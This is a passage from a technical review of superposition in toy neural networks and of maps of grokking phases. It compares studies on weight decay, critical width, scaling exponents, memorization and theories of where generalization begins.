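Guo and colleagues next made the density of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to 1/i^ε, with E held fixed. A larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal. The critical width then increased, because the network stores features roughly in order of frequency and the last ones are now rarer, so omitting them adds less to the loss. The loss nevertheless fell. Frequent features took up more of the hidden space and had less crosstalk, which helps because they are active most often. The limiting formula treats all stored features alike and does not predict this fall. A correction for small differences in frequency correctly predicts the direction of these changes but overestimates their size.

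The boundary exists only when feature frequencies are not too unequal. For ε up to about 1, features still divide into stored and omitted. At ε = 2, column lengths shrink gradually from the most frequent feature to the rarest, so there are no longer two groups for an order parameter to separate. Word frequencies in natural language follow a similar law with an exponent close to 1, so it is doubtful that features distributed like words would have a clear boundary.

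### Weight decay as the control parameter

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) had already varied weight decay in the same toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which is separate from the grokking study by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues. Their main sweep used 1,000 features, widths from 10 to 100, ten values of weight decay and 17 levels of inequality between feature frequencies. On average, one feature was active at a time. The order parameter was the fraction of features whose columns were longer than 1/2. Most lengths were close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold made little difference.

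With large weight decay, a network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. With small weight decay, it represented nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition. This pattern held for every degree of inequality they tried. The fraction of features represented changed smoothly between the extremes, so weak and strong superposition are two ends of a range rather than sharply separated phases. Guo and colleagues' partial phase, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions but not all of them, lies between the two.

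The direction agrees with the hand calculation for two features, in which a penalty on the weights makes rare features not worth storing. However, "small" weight decay in this study includes negative values, which in Liu and colleagues' training rule pull every column towards length 1. Their largest networks, with 10,240 features, used a value of −1 for strong superposition and 0.1 for weak. At −1 the training rule pushes the network to represent every feature, so strong superposition there doesn't show that the data alone would produce it.

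This helped Liu and colleagues, who wanted to know how superposition affects the loss. Weight decay let them change the amount of superposition while keeping the data the same. Such an experiment is better evidence about the effects of superposition than about its causes.

Width probably had little effect on whether the networks dropped features. For n = 1,000 features with an average of E = 1 active, E·log(n/E) is about 7, which is below every width in the sweep. This is only a rough check, because the formula assumes that E is much larger than 1 and that all features are equally frequent. It suggests that the networks had room for all their features and that positive weight decay was the main reason they left some out.

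### How the loss falls with width

The loss of large language models tends to fall as a power of model size, a pattern called a neural scaling law. Liu and colleagues asked whether superposition could cause this. They fitted the loss of their toy networks to 1/m^a, where m is the network's width and a larger exponent a means that loss falls faster as width grows.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network ignores. It is close to 4/3 times their total frequency, so it depends on how quickly frequency falls off with rank. If the i-th feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores the top m features, the loss exponent a is about α − 1. For α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by 29%. If frequencies fall off in some other way, the loss may not follow a power law.

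Under strong superposition the loss comes from overlaps, and squared overlaps shrink as 1/m for the geometric reason given above. In the networks with 10,240 features, a was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Doubling the width therefore roughly halved the loss under each distribution, except when frequencies were very unequal. Liu and colleagues summarize their measurements with the rule that a is the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), but could derive only its two extremes. Networks with stronger superposition also had a lower loss at the same width.

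The 1/m law holds only in the full phase of Guo and colleagues' later map. A network below the critical width gains little from extra dimensions until it has enough to store everything. The studies also differ on how loss grows with E, the number of active features. Liu and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to E for values between 1 and about 7.5, whereas Guo and colleagues found roughly quadratic growth in the full phase. The quadratic formula assumes that many features are active at once, which may account for the difference.

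### The check on language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature. The last part of a language model, its output head, uses a separate row of weights for each token to turn the hidden numbers into that token's score. These rows correspond to the toy model's columns.

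No row had a length near zero, even though a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the models have at most a few thousand dimensions. By the toy model's definition, the output heads are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line. They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the results with a shared exponent and coefficient and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for Chinchilla, another family of language models.

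The match is encouraging because the toy model predicted an exponent near 1 without any fitting to language, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Rows pointing in random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so that measurement does not show that training arranged them in any particular way. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues accept that the layers before the output head contribute to the loss, and argue that this contribution may happen to shrink at a similar rate. They also cite another toy model in which the loss scales as 1/m because many units do the same task and their errors average out. They think this explanation applies mainly to networks with excess capacity, but the two explanations could not be distinguished by the exponent alone.

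*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly finds that the measurements support one interpretation of the output head but don't identify what makes the whole network's loss scale. A stronger test would use measured interference to predict how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

The map's weight decay axis carries over poorly to language models. In the toy model, strong superposition came from very small or negative weight decay. Language models have it without any rule that lengthens their weights, and Liu and colleagues did not establish why, so it may well arise in a different way. They suggest that the loss function used for language may favour it, because lowering the score of an unlikely token requires a row of non-zero length. They also point out that m dimensions can hold about m²/2 vectors with small, nearly equal overlaps, and that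 m²/2 is larger than the number of tokens in these models.

### Storing examples instead of features

All the networks so far received new inputs at every step. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, instead trained the toy model on a fixed set of T examples and varied T. They used 10,000 features at a density of 0.001, so about ten were active in each example, and they rescaled every example to the same length. They set weight decay to 0.01. Most of the networks had two hidden dimensions, so the researchers could plot their hidden representations.

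When T was small, the features' columns formed a shapeless scatter when plotted. Henighan and colleagues then plotted the network's hidden numbers for each training example, and these formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. To measure this, they applied Elhage and colleagues' dimensionality formula to examples as well as features, using the examples' hidden numbers in place of the features' columns.

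For small training sets, each example's dimensionality was 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions, while every feature's dimensionality was small. For large training sets, five features had large dimensionality, and their columns formed a pentagon. The network barely represented the other 9,995 features. The critical width for ten active features among 10,000 is about 69 times an unknown constant, so a network with two dimensions should leave out most features.

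Memorization in this model is therefore superposition of training examples rather than features. Two examples that each have ten of the 10,000 features active rarely share an active feature. Training examples also never occur together, so the network can treat each one as an extremely sparse feature.

A simple case shows how two dimensions can hold many examples. Suppose no two of the T examples share an active feature, and their hidden vectors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius R. Neighbouring vectors then overlap by R²·cos(360°/T). A negative bias can cancel exactly this much, leaving no output for the wrong examples. The output for the right example has the correct size if R² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)). R is 1.2 for five examples and 6.8 for thirty. Each additional example requires longer vectors, which weight decay penalizes. In the trained networks, the vectors were longest at around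 30 examples and became much shorter at intermediate training set sizes.

Between the two regimes, the arrangements were messy, and the loss on unseen inputs rose with more data before it fell. This pattern is an instance of double descent. To check that it did not depend on having two dimensions, Henighan and colleagues varied both T and the width, training four networks at each point of the grid. In some regions of the grid, more data or a wider network increased the loss on unseen inputs.

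### What sets the boundary between the two regimes

Adam Jermyn replicated the two-dimensional experiment in a comment published with the paper and found the same three regimes at different training set sizes. Features became dominant at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000, and the messy regime began at about 100 rather than 700. In that regime the loss on unseen inputs reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause. In the post *more findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn also reports double descent with fewer and less sparse features, with other loss functions and with an added ReLU. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the two regimes exist than there is for where the boundary between them lies.

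Jermyn then tested two explanations that Henighan and colleagues had proposed for the training set size, T, at which the network switches from storing examples to learning features. The first was that storing examples fails because weight decay keeps the vectors too short, so stronger weight decay should move the boundary to smaller training sets. The second was that the network can learn a feature only after seeing it several times in different combinations, so the boundary should depend on how often each feature appears in the training set, which is T times the density.

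The boundary did not move when Jermyn changed the weight decay. When Jermyn changed the density, networks began to store features once each feature had appeared about ten times. At a density of 0.001, that takes about 10,000 examples, between the 5,000 of the original experiment and the 20,000 of the replication. This is good evidence for the second explanation, because the two explanations make different predictions about the same map. That explanation may be incomplete, since the results for different densities matched less closely in networks with more hidden dimensions.

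Grokking research also has a boundary along the data axis, called the critical dataset size. The theories that explain it rely on weight decay, but weight decay had no visible effect on the boundary here.

Jermyn also found that one network can store both features and individual training examples. In a training set of 30,000 examples, large enough for features to dominate, Jermyn included one example five times. The network stored that example alongside four features, in the place where it would normally have put a fifth feature. On a map coloured only by loss on unseen inputs, this network could easily fall in the same region as one that had stored five features.

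## Grokking maps drawn from accuracy curves

Researchers can map grokking without examining the internals of any network. For each training run, they record accuracy over time on the training examples and on validation examples, which the network never trains on, and then label the run based on the two curves. Liu and colleagues' 2022 study of grokking used four labels, all of which depend on when accuracy first passes 90%.

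A run counts as confusion if training accuracy does not pass 90% within 100,000 steps. It counts as memorization if training accuracy passes 90% in that time but validation accuracy does not. If both pass 90%, the run counts as comprehension when validation accuracy does so fewer than 1,000 steps after training accuracy, and as grokking otherwise. Comprehension and grokking therefore differ only in timing, so two networks with the same mechanism can be in different phases.

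### Where the four phases lie

Most of Liu and colleagues' maps come from a toy model that learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The model gives each number an adjustable position on a line, called its embedding, and adds the positions of the two inputs. A small network, the decoder, then turns the total into an answer. Since the model already adds the positions, training only has to find good positions and a decoder that works with them. The training set contains 45 of the 55 different addition problems, and the validation set contains the other 10. Validation accuracy therefore changes in steps of ten percentage points. A run must get all ten problems right to pass 90%, so a single wrong answer can change its label from comprehension to memorization.

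The first map plots the learning rate of the embeddings against that of the decoder. A network with slow embeddings and a fast decoder memorizes. Liu and colleagues describe this as a competition, in which the decoder fits the training sums before the embeddings of the numbers have moved into a useful order. A network with fast embeddings and a very slow decoder generalizes, but takes a long time. Comprehension requires embeddings that learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

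For the other maps, Liu and colleagues fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. These maps cover two versions of addition and a permutation task, in which the network predicts the result of applying one reordering of three objects after another, out of six possible reorderings. All three maps contain all four phases. At high decoder learning rates, memorization occupies the corner with little weight decay and confusion the corner with strong weight decay. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization, and they conclude that it is a sign of badly chosen training conditions. In further sweeps of the addition model, starting the embeddings close together favoured comprehension, as did combining large batches with a low decoder learning rate. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

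Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on addition modulo 53. Here, unlike in the toy model, some weight decay on the decoder made generalization much faster. They conjecture that the difference comes from the number of dimensions per embedding. The transformer had 256 and the toy model one, so the transformer had far more freedom to fit the training sums in a complicated way, and weight decay pushed it toward a simpler one. The conjecture is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in architecture and task, and the transformer had to learn the addition step itself. Varying only the embedding dimension would test the conjecture. Strong dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, brought the time to generalize below 1,000 steps, so grokking disappeared from those runs.

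The last map concerns MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images instead of 50,000 and enlarged the initial weights to produce grokking at all. They treated the last layer as the decoder. Confusion again appears at a high learning rate with strong weight decay, and comprehension borders on it. Memorization, however, appears at a low decoder learning rate, not a high one as in the toy model. The phases also have a different meaning here, because validation accuracy only had to reach 60%, so a network that misreads nearly 40% of digits can count as comprehension.

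### One run under several rules

Suppose that a network's training accuracy passes 90% at step 2,000 and 95% at step 2,500. Its validation accuracy is 55% at step 2,500 and 60% at step 2,900, then climbs slowly, passing 90% at step 60,000 and 95% at step 120,000. It reaches 97% when training ends at step 150,000. Small changes to the rule can give this invented run any of the four labels.

| Rule | Label | Reason |
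|---|---|---|
| 90% for both, 100,000 steps | Grokking | Validation follows training by 58,000 steps |
| Same, but 50,000 steps | Memorization | Validation has not yet passed 90% |
| Same, but 1,500 steps | Confusion | Training has not yet passed 90% |
| 95% for both, 100,000 steps | Memorization | Validation passes 95% only at step 120,000 |
| 90% for training, 60% for validation, 100,000 steps | Comprehension | Validation follows training by 900 steps |

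The 1,000-step limit on the delay causes a problem for maps with a learning rate axis. If the learning rate is ten times lower, each step changes the weights by roughly a tenth as much, so both curves may keep their shape but take ten times as many steps. A delay of 300 steps would then become 3,000, and the rule would label the run grokking instead of comprehension. Part of the boundary between these two phases may therefore come from measuring the delay in steps.

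Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, use the same four names with a rule that avoids this. A run counts as comprehension or grokking only if its final accuracy is at least 95% on both sets. It is comprehension if validation accuracy is already at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%, and grokking otherwise. The invented run had reached 55% by then, so it is comprehension under their rule and grokking under Liu and colleagues'. If training had stopped at step 100,000, the run would have been memorization, because its final validation accuracy would have been below 95%.

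Tian and colleagues drew their maps for a harder task, xʸ modulo 1997. They varied learning rate and weight decay, and repeated the sweep with different limits on x and y, from 97 to 1997. As the limits rose, memorization disappeared and comprehension became more common, but no run in these maps counted as grokking. When they changed the modulus to 997, grokking appeared at intermediate limits. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between the weights that fit the training examples and those that fit the validation examples.

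Tian and colleagues cut the number of passes through the data from 150,000 for the smallest table to 2,000 for the largest, or from about 150,000 weight updates to 62,000. The shorter training cannot have made them miss grokking on the largest table, because a run that was about to grok would have counted as memorization, and no run on that table did. At intermediate sizes, some of the memorizing runs might have generalized later. The researchers also assumed part of the confusion region. Once two successive values of weight decay had produced confusion at a given learning rate, they marked all higher values as confusion without training networks at those values.

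### Three critical values for weight decay

Three sweeps from 2026 gave critical weight decays of about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.016 for networks trained on modular arithmetic. All three used AdamW, a training method that shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay.

The highest value comes from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026). Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using three widths and four values each of data fraction, learning rate and weight decay. Each of the 384 configurations had one seed and ran for up to 150,000 steps. Training diverged in 28 runs. Of the other 356 runs, 297 reached 95% test accuracy, and Kataria counts all of these as grokking. Some reached that accuracy only 100 steps after fitting the training data, which Liu and colleagues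 would call comprehension. Kataria's boundary therefore separates networks that generalized within the step limit from those that did not, whether or not generalization was delayed.

Nearly all runs with a weight decay of 1.0 or more generalized, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical value of about 1.0 the memorizing solution is stable, so training does not leave it. The data do not support this well, since many runs below 1.0 did generalize. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, one with a weight decay of 0.1 generalized every time, after about 13,000 steps on average, and one with a weight decay of 3 failed once.

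Kataria's own formula for the time to generalize suggests a simpler explanation. Fitted to the successful runs, it makes the time proportional to

H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the data fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only a sixth or so. The formula has no critical weight decay. Lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.1 multiplies the time by 4.4, so a run that needs 40,000 steps at 1.0 would need about 175,000 at 0.1 and miss the limit of 150,000. A boundary of this kind would move if training went on for longer. The accuracy threshold matters much less in this sweep. Raising it from 85% to 99% reduces the number of successful runs only from 301 to 287.

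Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, adjusted the budget to the weight decay, from 30,000 steps at 1.0 to 250,000 at 0.1. Small transformers learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, with three seeds at each of five non-zero values of weight decay. To count as grokking, a run had to reach 98% test accuracy and hold it for three evaluations in a row. Every run with non-zero weight decay did so. The average step at which accuracy on addition first reached 90% was:

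| Weight decay | Steps to 90% on addition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 |

Xu places a critical weight decay near 0.3, which separates fast generalization from slow rather than success from failure. This division is hard to see in the generalization times, which grow smoothly as weight decay falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The time is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, with their product staying between about 8,100 and 9,800. Xu also points to the curvature of the loss, which changes strongly with weight decay above 0.3 and little below it.

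When Xu added a third task, the runs with a weight decay of 0.1 needed between 149,200 and 227,500 steps to reach 90% accuracy on addition. Under a limit of 100,000 steps, all three seeds would have counted as memorization. The networks trained without weight decay did not generalize within their budgets of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. However, Tian and colleagues observed grokking on addition modulo 97 with weight decay set to zero, so weight decay is not always necessary. The difference may be due to dropout, which their network used and Xu's did not.

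The lowest value comes from the sweep with the most seeds per setting. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 in 210 runs, with 13 values of weight decay and 10 to 30 seeds at each. Verma fitted an S-shaped curve to the fraction of runs that generalized and estimated the boundary at 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Almost no runs generalized below the boundary. With weight decay between 0.1 and 2.0, 90 to 100% of runs generalized, and the time they took fell across that range from 1,090 epochs, or passes through the training data, to 83. An epoch took at most about ten steps, so the fastest runs generalized within 1,000 steps, too soon to count as grokking under Liu and colleagues' definition.

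The narrow interval applies only to this network and training procedure. When four arithmetic operations were pooled and training was limited to 10,000 epochs, the estimate was 0.0077 for a network of the same size and 0.0128 for a larger one. Three other architectures gave values between 0.0144 and 0.0511 for addition. Verma also gives a rough derivation of the critical value as the weight decay needed to shrink the weights far enough within a fixed training time. If so, a longer run should have a lower critical value, as in Kataria's formula.

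Weight decay can also be too high. The small transformer collapsed at a weight decay of 10, and an 85-million-parameter version collapsed at 1.0, where the small one generalized reliably. Some networks also generalized and later lost the ability. Of 20 runs that Verma continued to 20,000 epochs, 16 still generalized at the end. A run that loses the ability counts as a success if runs are classified by when accuracy first passes a threshold, but as a failure if they are classified by final accuracy.

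### Which examples, and how many

Maps with a data axis usually show only the fraction of examples used for training. Tian and colleagues found that the choice of examples can matter as much. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 97, where 60 + 50 and 50 + 60 are separate entries in the table with the same answer. The transformer grokked when it was trained on a random half of the table. When they kept both entries of every such pair in the same half, either training or validation, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions, although the training set was just as large.

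The explanation seems to be that a network can infer b + a from a + b. A random half of the table contains at least one sum from about 75% of these pairs, but a half made up of complete pairs covers only 50%. Tian and colleagues then varied this coverage in two ways. With random splits, grokking appeared between 40% and 45% of the table, where coverage rises from 64% to 70%. When they gradually broke up the pairs in a training set of fixed size, it appeared between 65% and 68% coverage. Coverage therefore predicts the boundary better than size does. Liu and colleagues' toy model ignores the order of the two numbers, so its data fraction already measures coverage.

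However, a coverage of 0.5 can be enough. In Kataria's repeated runs, one network trained on a random 30% of the sums modulo 113, a coverage of about 0.51, and generalized with all five seeds. It had a weight decay of 0.3, while Tian and colleagues used none when comparing splits. The amount of data a network needs probably depends on its weight decay, so a critical data fraction measured at one weight decay may not hold at another.

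*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, by Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), is an early attempt to find such a boundary outside arithmetic. They made simple language models grok by rescaling the initial weights and adjusting weight decay, much as Liu and colleagues had done for images. They then varied the amount of text and distinguished three regimes, in which the data were insufficient, sufficient or more than sufficient for generalization. The critical data size increased with model size. The change was smoother on language data than in arithmetic, so the critical size depends more on the accuracy chosen as the cut-off. Because the initialization was altered, it is also unclear whether language models have a similar boundary under ordinary training.

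### From accuracy to mechanism

A network in the confusion phase has no mechanism that works even on its training examples. Memorization means only that the network had no rule that worked across the table by the end of training, and it may still contain parts of one. Networks that generalize on modular addition often represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Tian and colleagues found that some frequencies already stood out in the output weights of a network whose validation accuracy had stayed low, although much less clearly than in a network that had grokked.

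A map drawn from accuracy can also use the same label for two different failures. Verma's map uses one symbol for every run that did not generalize, at both ends of the weight decay axis. To tell these failures apart, Verma measured the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. At a weight decay of 10, all the heads had identical attention patterns, so these networks had failed differently from those with too little weight decay.

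Liu and colleagues tested one way that networks in the toy model might generalize. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same total as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 will also get 5 + 9 right. They used only the positions to predict how many sums each network would get right, and for addition the predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy. For permutations, networks did better than this method predicted. Liu and colleagues infer that these networks had some further way of generalizing, which could not have been found from the accuracy labels.

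A network may score highly without learning the rule the researcher has in mind. Some of Kataria's networks trained on 97% of the addition table. Suppose one had memorized its training sums and learned only that the order of the two numbers does not matter. It could then answer any test sum whose reversed version was in the training data. These would make up about 96% of the test sums, enough to pass the 95% threshold without learning modular addition. This shortcut probably does not explain Kataria's overall results, because it does not work for division, where the time to generalize depended on the data fraction in nearly the same way. A researcher could rule it out for a particular network by testing it on sums for which both orders were missing from the training data.

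## Theories that predict where grokking begins

An accuracy map shows where networks fail to generalize within a given training time. Several theories derive the boundary of that region from an account of what happens inside the network, but they differ on what determines it. In one theory, the training examples have to determine how the network arranges its numbers. In another, memorizing the examples has to be less efficient than learning the rule. In a third, the boundary depends mainly on the length of training, and in a fourth, on how far the solutions for the training data differ from those for the validation data. Experimenters can distinguish some of these theories by changing the weight decay, the choice of examples or the number of steps. Comparisons of grokking with first-order transitions or with glasses need other tests, because they concern the type of transition.

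### Pairs with equal sums

Liu and colleagues proposed the first of these theories in their 2022 study of grokking. The theory applies to their toy model, which adds the positions of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder.

Suppose the training examples include 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which have the same answer. If the decoder never gives the same answer for two different sums of positions, a network that gets both examples right must satisfy E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, where Eₖ is the position of the number k, so 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2. Any two training pairs with equal sums give an equation of this kind. Liu and colleagues call it a parallelogram because, when it involves four different numbers, their positions in two dimensions form the corners of a parallelogram.

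With enough equations, the numbers Eₖ must be evenly spaced, so Eₖ = a + kb, and only the starting point a and the spacing b remain free. All pairs (i, j) with the same sum i + j then have the same total Eᵢ + Eⱼ, so the decoder can answer a held-out pair if the training set contained any other pair with that sum.

The numbers 0 to 3 form ten pairs if order does not matter. Training on (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2) gives two equations. The pairs that sum to 2 put 1 halfway between 0 and 2, and the pairs that sum to 4 put 2 halfway between 1 and 3, so all four numbers must be evenly spaced. Training on (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) and (0,3) gives no equations, because the four sums are all different. Almost any arrangement of the numbers then fits the data. Both training sets contain 40% of the pairs, so the data fraction determines only how likely a random training set is to fix the line. A count of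 all possible training sets gives these probabilities:

| Training pairs (of 10) | Training sets that fix the line |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 9 | 100% |

Liu and colleagues calculated the corresponding probability for the numbers 0 to 9, which form 55 pairs. It rises steeply around a data fraction of 0.4, or 22 pairs. Counting equations roughly explains this rise. A group of n training pairs with the same sum gives n − 1 equations, so the total number of equations is the number of pairs minus the number of different sums. On average, 22 random pairs have 13.7 different sums, which leaves 8.3 equations, close to the eight needed to determine ten positions with two free choices. The estimate is rough because some equations may follow from others.

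To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of the pairs and counted the steps until the positions satisfied more than 95% of the possible equations. The count changed abruptly near a fraction of 0.4, as predicted. Above that fraction, the line formed faster with more data, which the theory also predicts, although the times did not match the predicted ones exactly. The permutation task had a similar change near 0.5.

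This is good evidence about how the toy model arranges its numbers, but weaker evidence about its accuracy. Liu and colleagues equate a fixed line with perfect generalization, which is not quite right for such small tables. In the example with the numbers 0 to 3, the four pairs that fix the line have sums of 2 and 4. None of the six held-out pairs has either sum, so the decoder was never trained on their sums and has no basis for answering them. Among the numbers 0 to 9, the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (8,9) and (9,9) are each the only pair with their sum. A random 40% of the table contains all four only about 2% of the time.

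Training also may not find the line even when the data determine it. Liu and colleagues trained networks on six of the ten pairs of numbers from 0 to 3, chosen so that they determine the line. The networks learned many different arrangements, depending on the learning rates and the random seed. The arrangements were closer to the line when the decoder learned relatively slowly. The theory therefore gives the least data that could determine the arrangement, and real networks may need more.

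For larger tables, this minimum becomes a very small share of the table, because the equations needed grow in proportion to the quantity of numbers, p, while the pairs grow as p². By the same count, ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 96 needs less than 5% of the table. The networks of Tian and colleagues needed about 45% for addition modulo 97.

Modular addition also breaks one of the theory's assumptions. If all pairs with the same remainder had the same total, the step from 96 to 0 would equal the step from 0 to 1. A row of evenly spaced numbers can return to its start only if the spacing is zero, which would put all the numbers in one place. Networks instead arrange the numbers in a circle, and the decoder gives the same answer for several different totals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to broaden their definition of a parallelogram to cover such decoders.

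### The cost of memorizing

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their explanation on weight decay instead. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest score. The training loss falls as the gap between the correct answer's logit and the others grows, so training keeps widening the gap even after the network gets every training example right. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

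The theory assumes that a network can contain one circuit that memorizes the training examples and another that computes the answer by a general rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to form, the network memorizes first. Later it can lower its loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, which raises validation accuracy.

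Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients are enough by simulating two ready-made circuits with adjustable strengths, and the simulation reproduced grokking. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, it never took over. The delay disappeared when they let both circuits grow at the same speed.

The boundary depends on the amount of training data. A generalizing circuit handles new examples without any change, so the weight norm it needs stays the same as the training set grows. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so the norm it needs increases. Suppose, for illustration, that raising the correct answer's score a given amount above the others requires a squared norm of 200 from the generalizing circuit and 0.1 per training example from the memorizing one. The two circuits need the same norm at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

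Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at a dataset size of 2,000. The theory therefore predicts that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. In Jermyn's experiment on storing examples in superposition, weight decay did not move the boundary, which fits this prediction, although the network and task were different.

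Varma and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 113 and measured the parameter norm that memorizing and generalizing networks needed to reach a given score. They made networks that could only memorize by giving the training sums random answers. For the generalizing networks, they trained on large datasets and used only networks that got more than 95% of their output from the wave-based rule such networks learn. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more training examples, and the generalizing networks did not. The norm varied a lot between seeds for both kinds of network.

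Random answers may be harder to memorize than real sums. A network that memorizes 60 + 50 = 110 can reuse the answer for 50 + 60, but random answers to the two sums are unrelated. If real sums are easier to memorize, measurements with random answers underestimate the critical size.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalized will lose its general rule if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, because memorizing then becomes more efficient than generalizing. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until every answer was right, then continued training on a small subset.

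With a small enough subset, accuracy on the removed sums fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed at 100%. The networks forgot the rule without learning anything new. Accuracy on the removed sums changed steeply with subset size, and the curves were almost the same for different values of weight decay. Most of nine further tasks gave the same result. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the theory predicted an effect that nobody had reported and predicted that weight decay would make no difference to it.

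Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the theory does not determine whether the network will use one of them or a mixture. A mixture would lead to semi-grokking, a delayed rise to a test accuracy well short of 100%. Varma and colleagues looked for it with 20 training set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples and ten seeds at each. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, and in one example the final test accuracy was 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%.

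Varma and colleagues suspect the slow runs found several generalizing circuits in succession, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. They expect many of their semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training. If so, those networks had not reached a balance between two circuits.

They regard a single critical dataset size as an oversimplification. Networks that started from random weights and semi-grokked to an accuracy of about 0.7 had around 2,000 training examples, while those that ungrokked to the same accuracy had only 800 to 1,000. At small dataset sizes, networks that started from a general rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution.

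The critical size is hard to see on an ordinary grokking map because generalization takes much longer as the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues put the critical size well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. In a sweep that trains each network for 100,000 steps, a network with slightly more data than the critical size would almost certainly count as memorizing.

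### Larger and smaller networks

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the explanation based on competing circuits to networks of different sizes. They divide a map of model size and amount of training data into four regions, each with a different training behaviour. A network's size limits how many examples it can memorize. A network too small to memorize its training set cannot grok in the usual sense, because it cannot fit every example before it has learned at least part of the rule.

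They used the same framework to explain double descent and reported experiments that support two predictions about where it occurs. They also extended it to networks that learn several tasks at once, where an ability may appear only above a certain model size.

Circuit efficiency alone does not determine how the critical dataset size changes with model size. A larger network may memorize more efficiently, but it may also implement the general rule more efficiently, and the critical dataset size depends on the ratio of the two efficiencies. Zhu and colleagues found that larger language models needed more data. In Tian and colleagues' maps for addition modulo 97, comprehension was more common when the standard network's layers, attention heads and width were halved, and rare when they were doubled. Both results suggest that extra capacity favours memorization, although the second partly reflects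 the delay before generalization.

### A boundary set by the training budget

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive a boundary in a map of learning rate against weight decay. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. They use this table to calculate how strongly the network responds to errors that follow a particular pattern across the examples. For modular addition, the useful patterns are waves of particular frequencies.

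Weight decay prevents the network from fitting its training examples exactly, even after it has classified all of them correctly. For a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a squared-error loss, the fraction of a pattern that remains unlearned after the initial fit is

2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the weight decay, in suitable units, and Λ is the strength of the network's response to that pattern. With λ = 0.1, a strong pattern with Λ = 10 has 2% left to learn, and a weak one with Λ = 0.2 has 50% left. The remaining error then strengthens the network's response to the pattern, according to

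dΛ/dt = 2λ · (ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

Here y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers, and a measures how strongly the error changes the response. The network generalizes when Λ becomes large enough for the pattern to correct most of the network's held-out answers.

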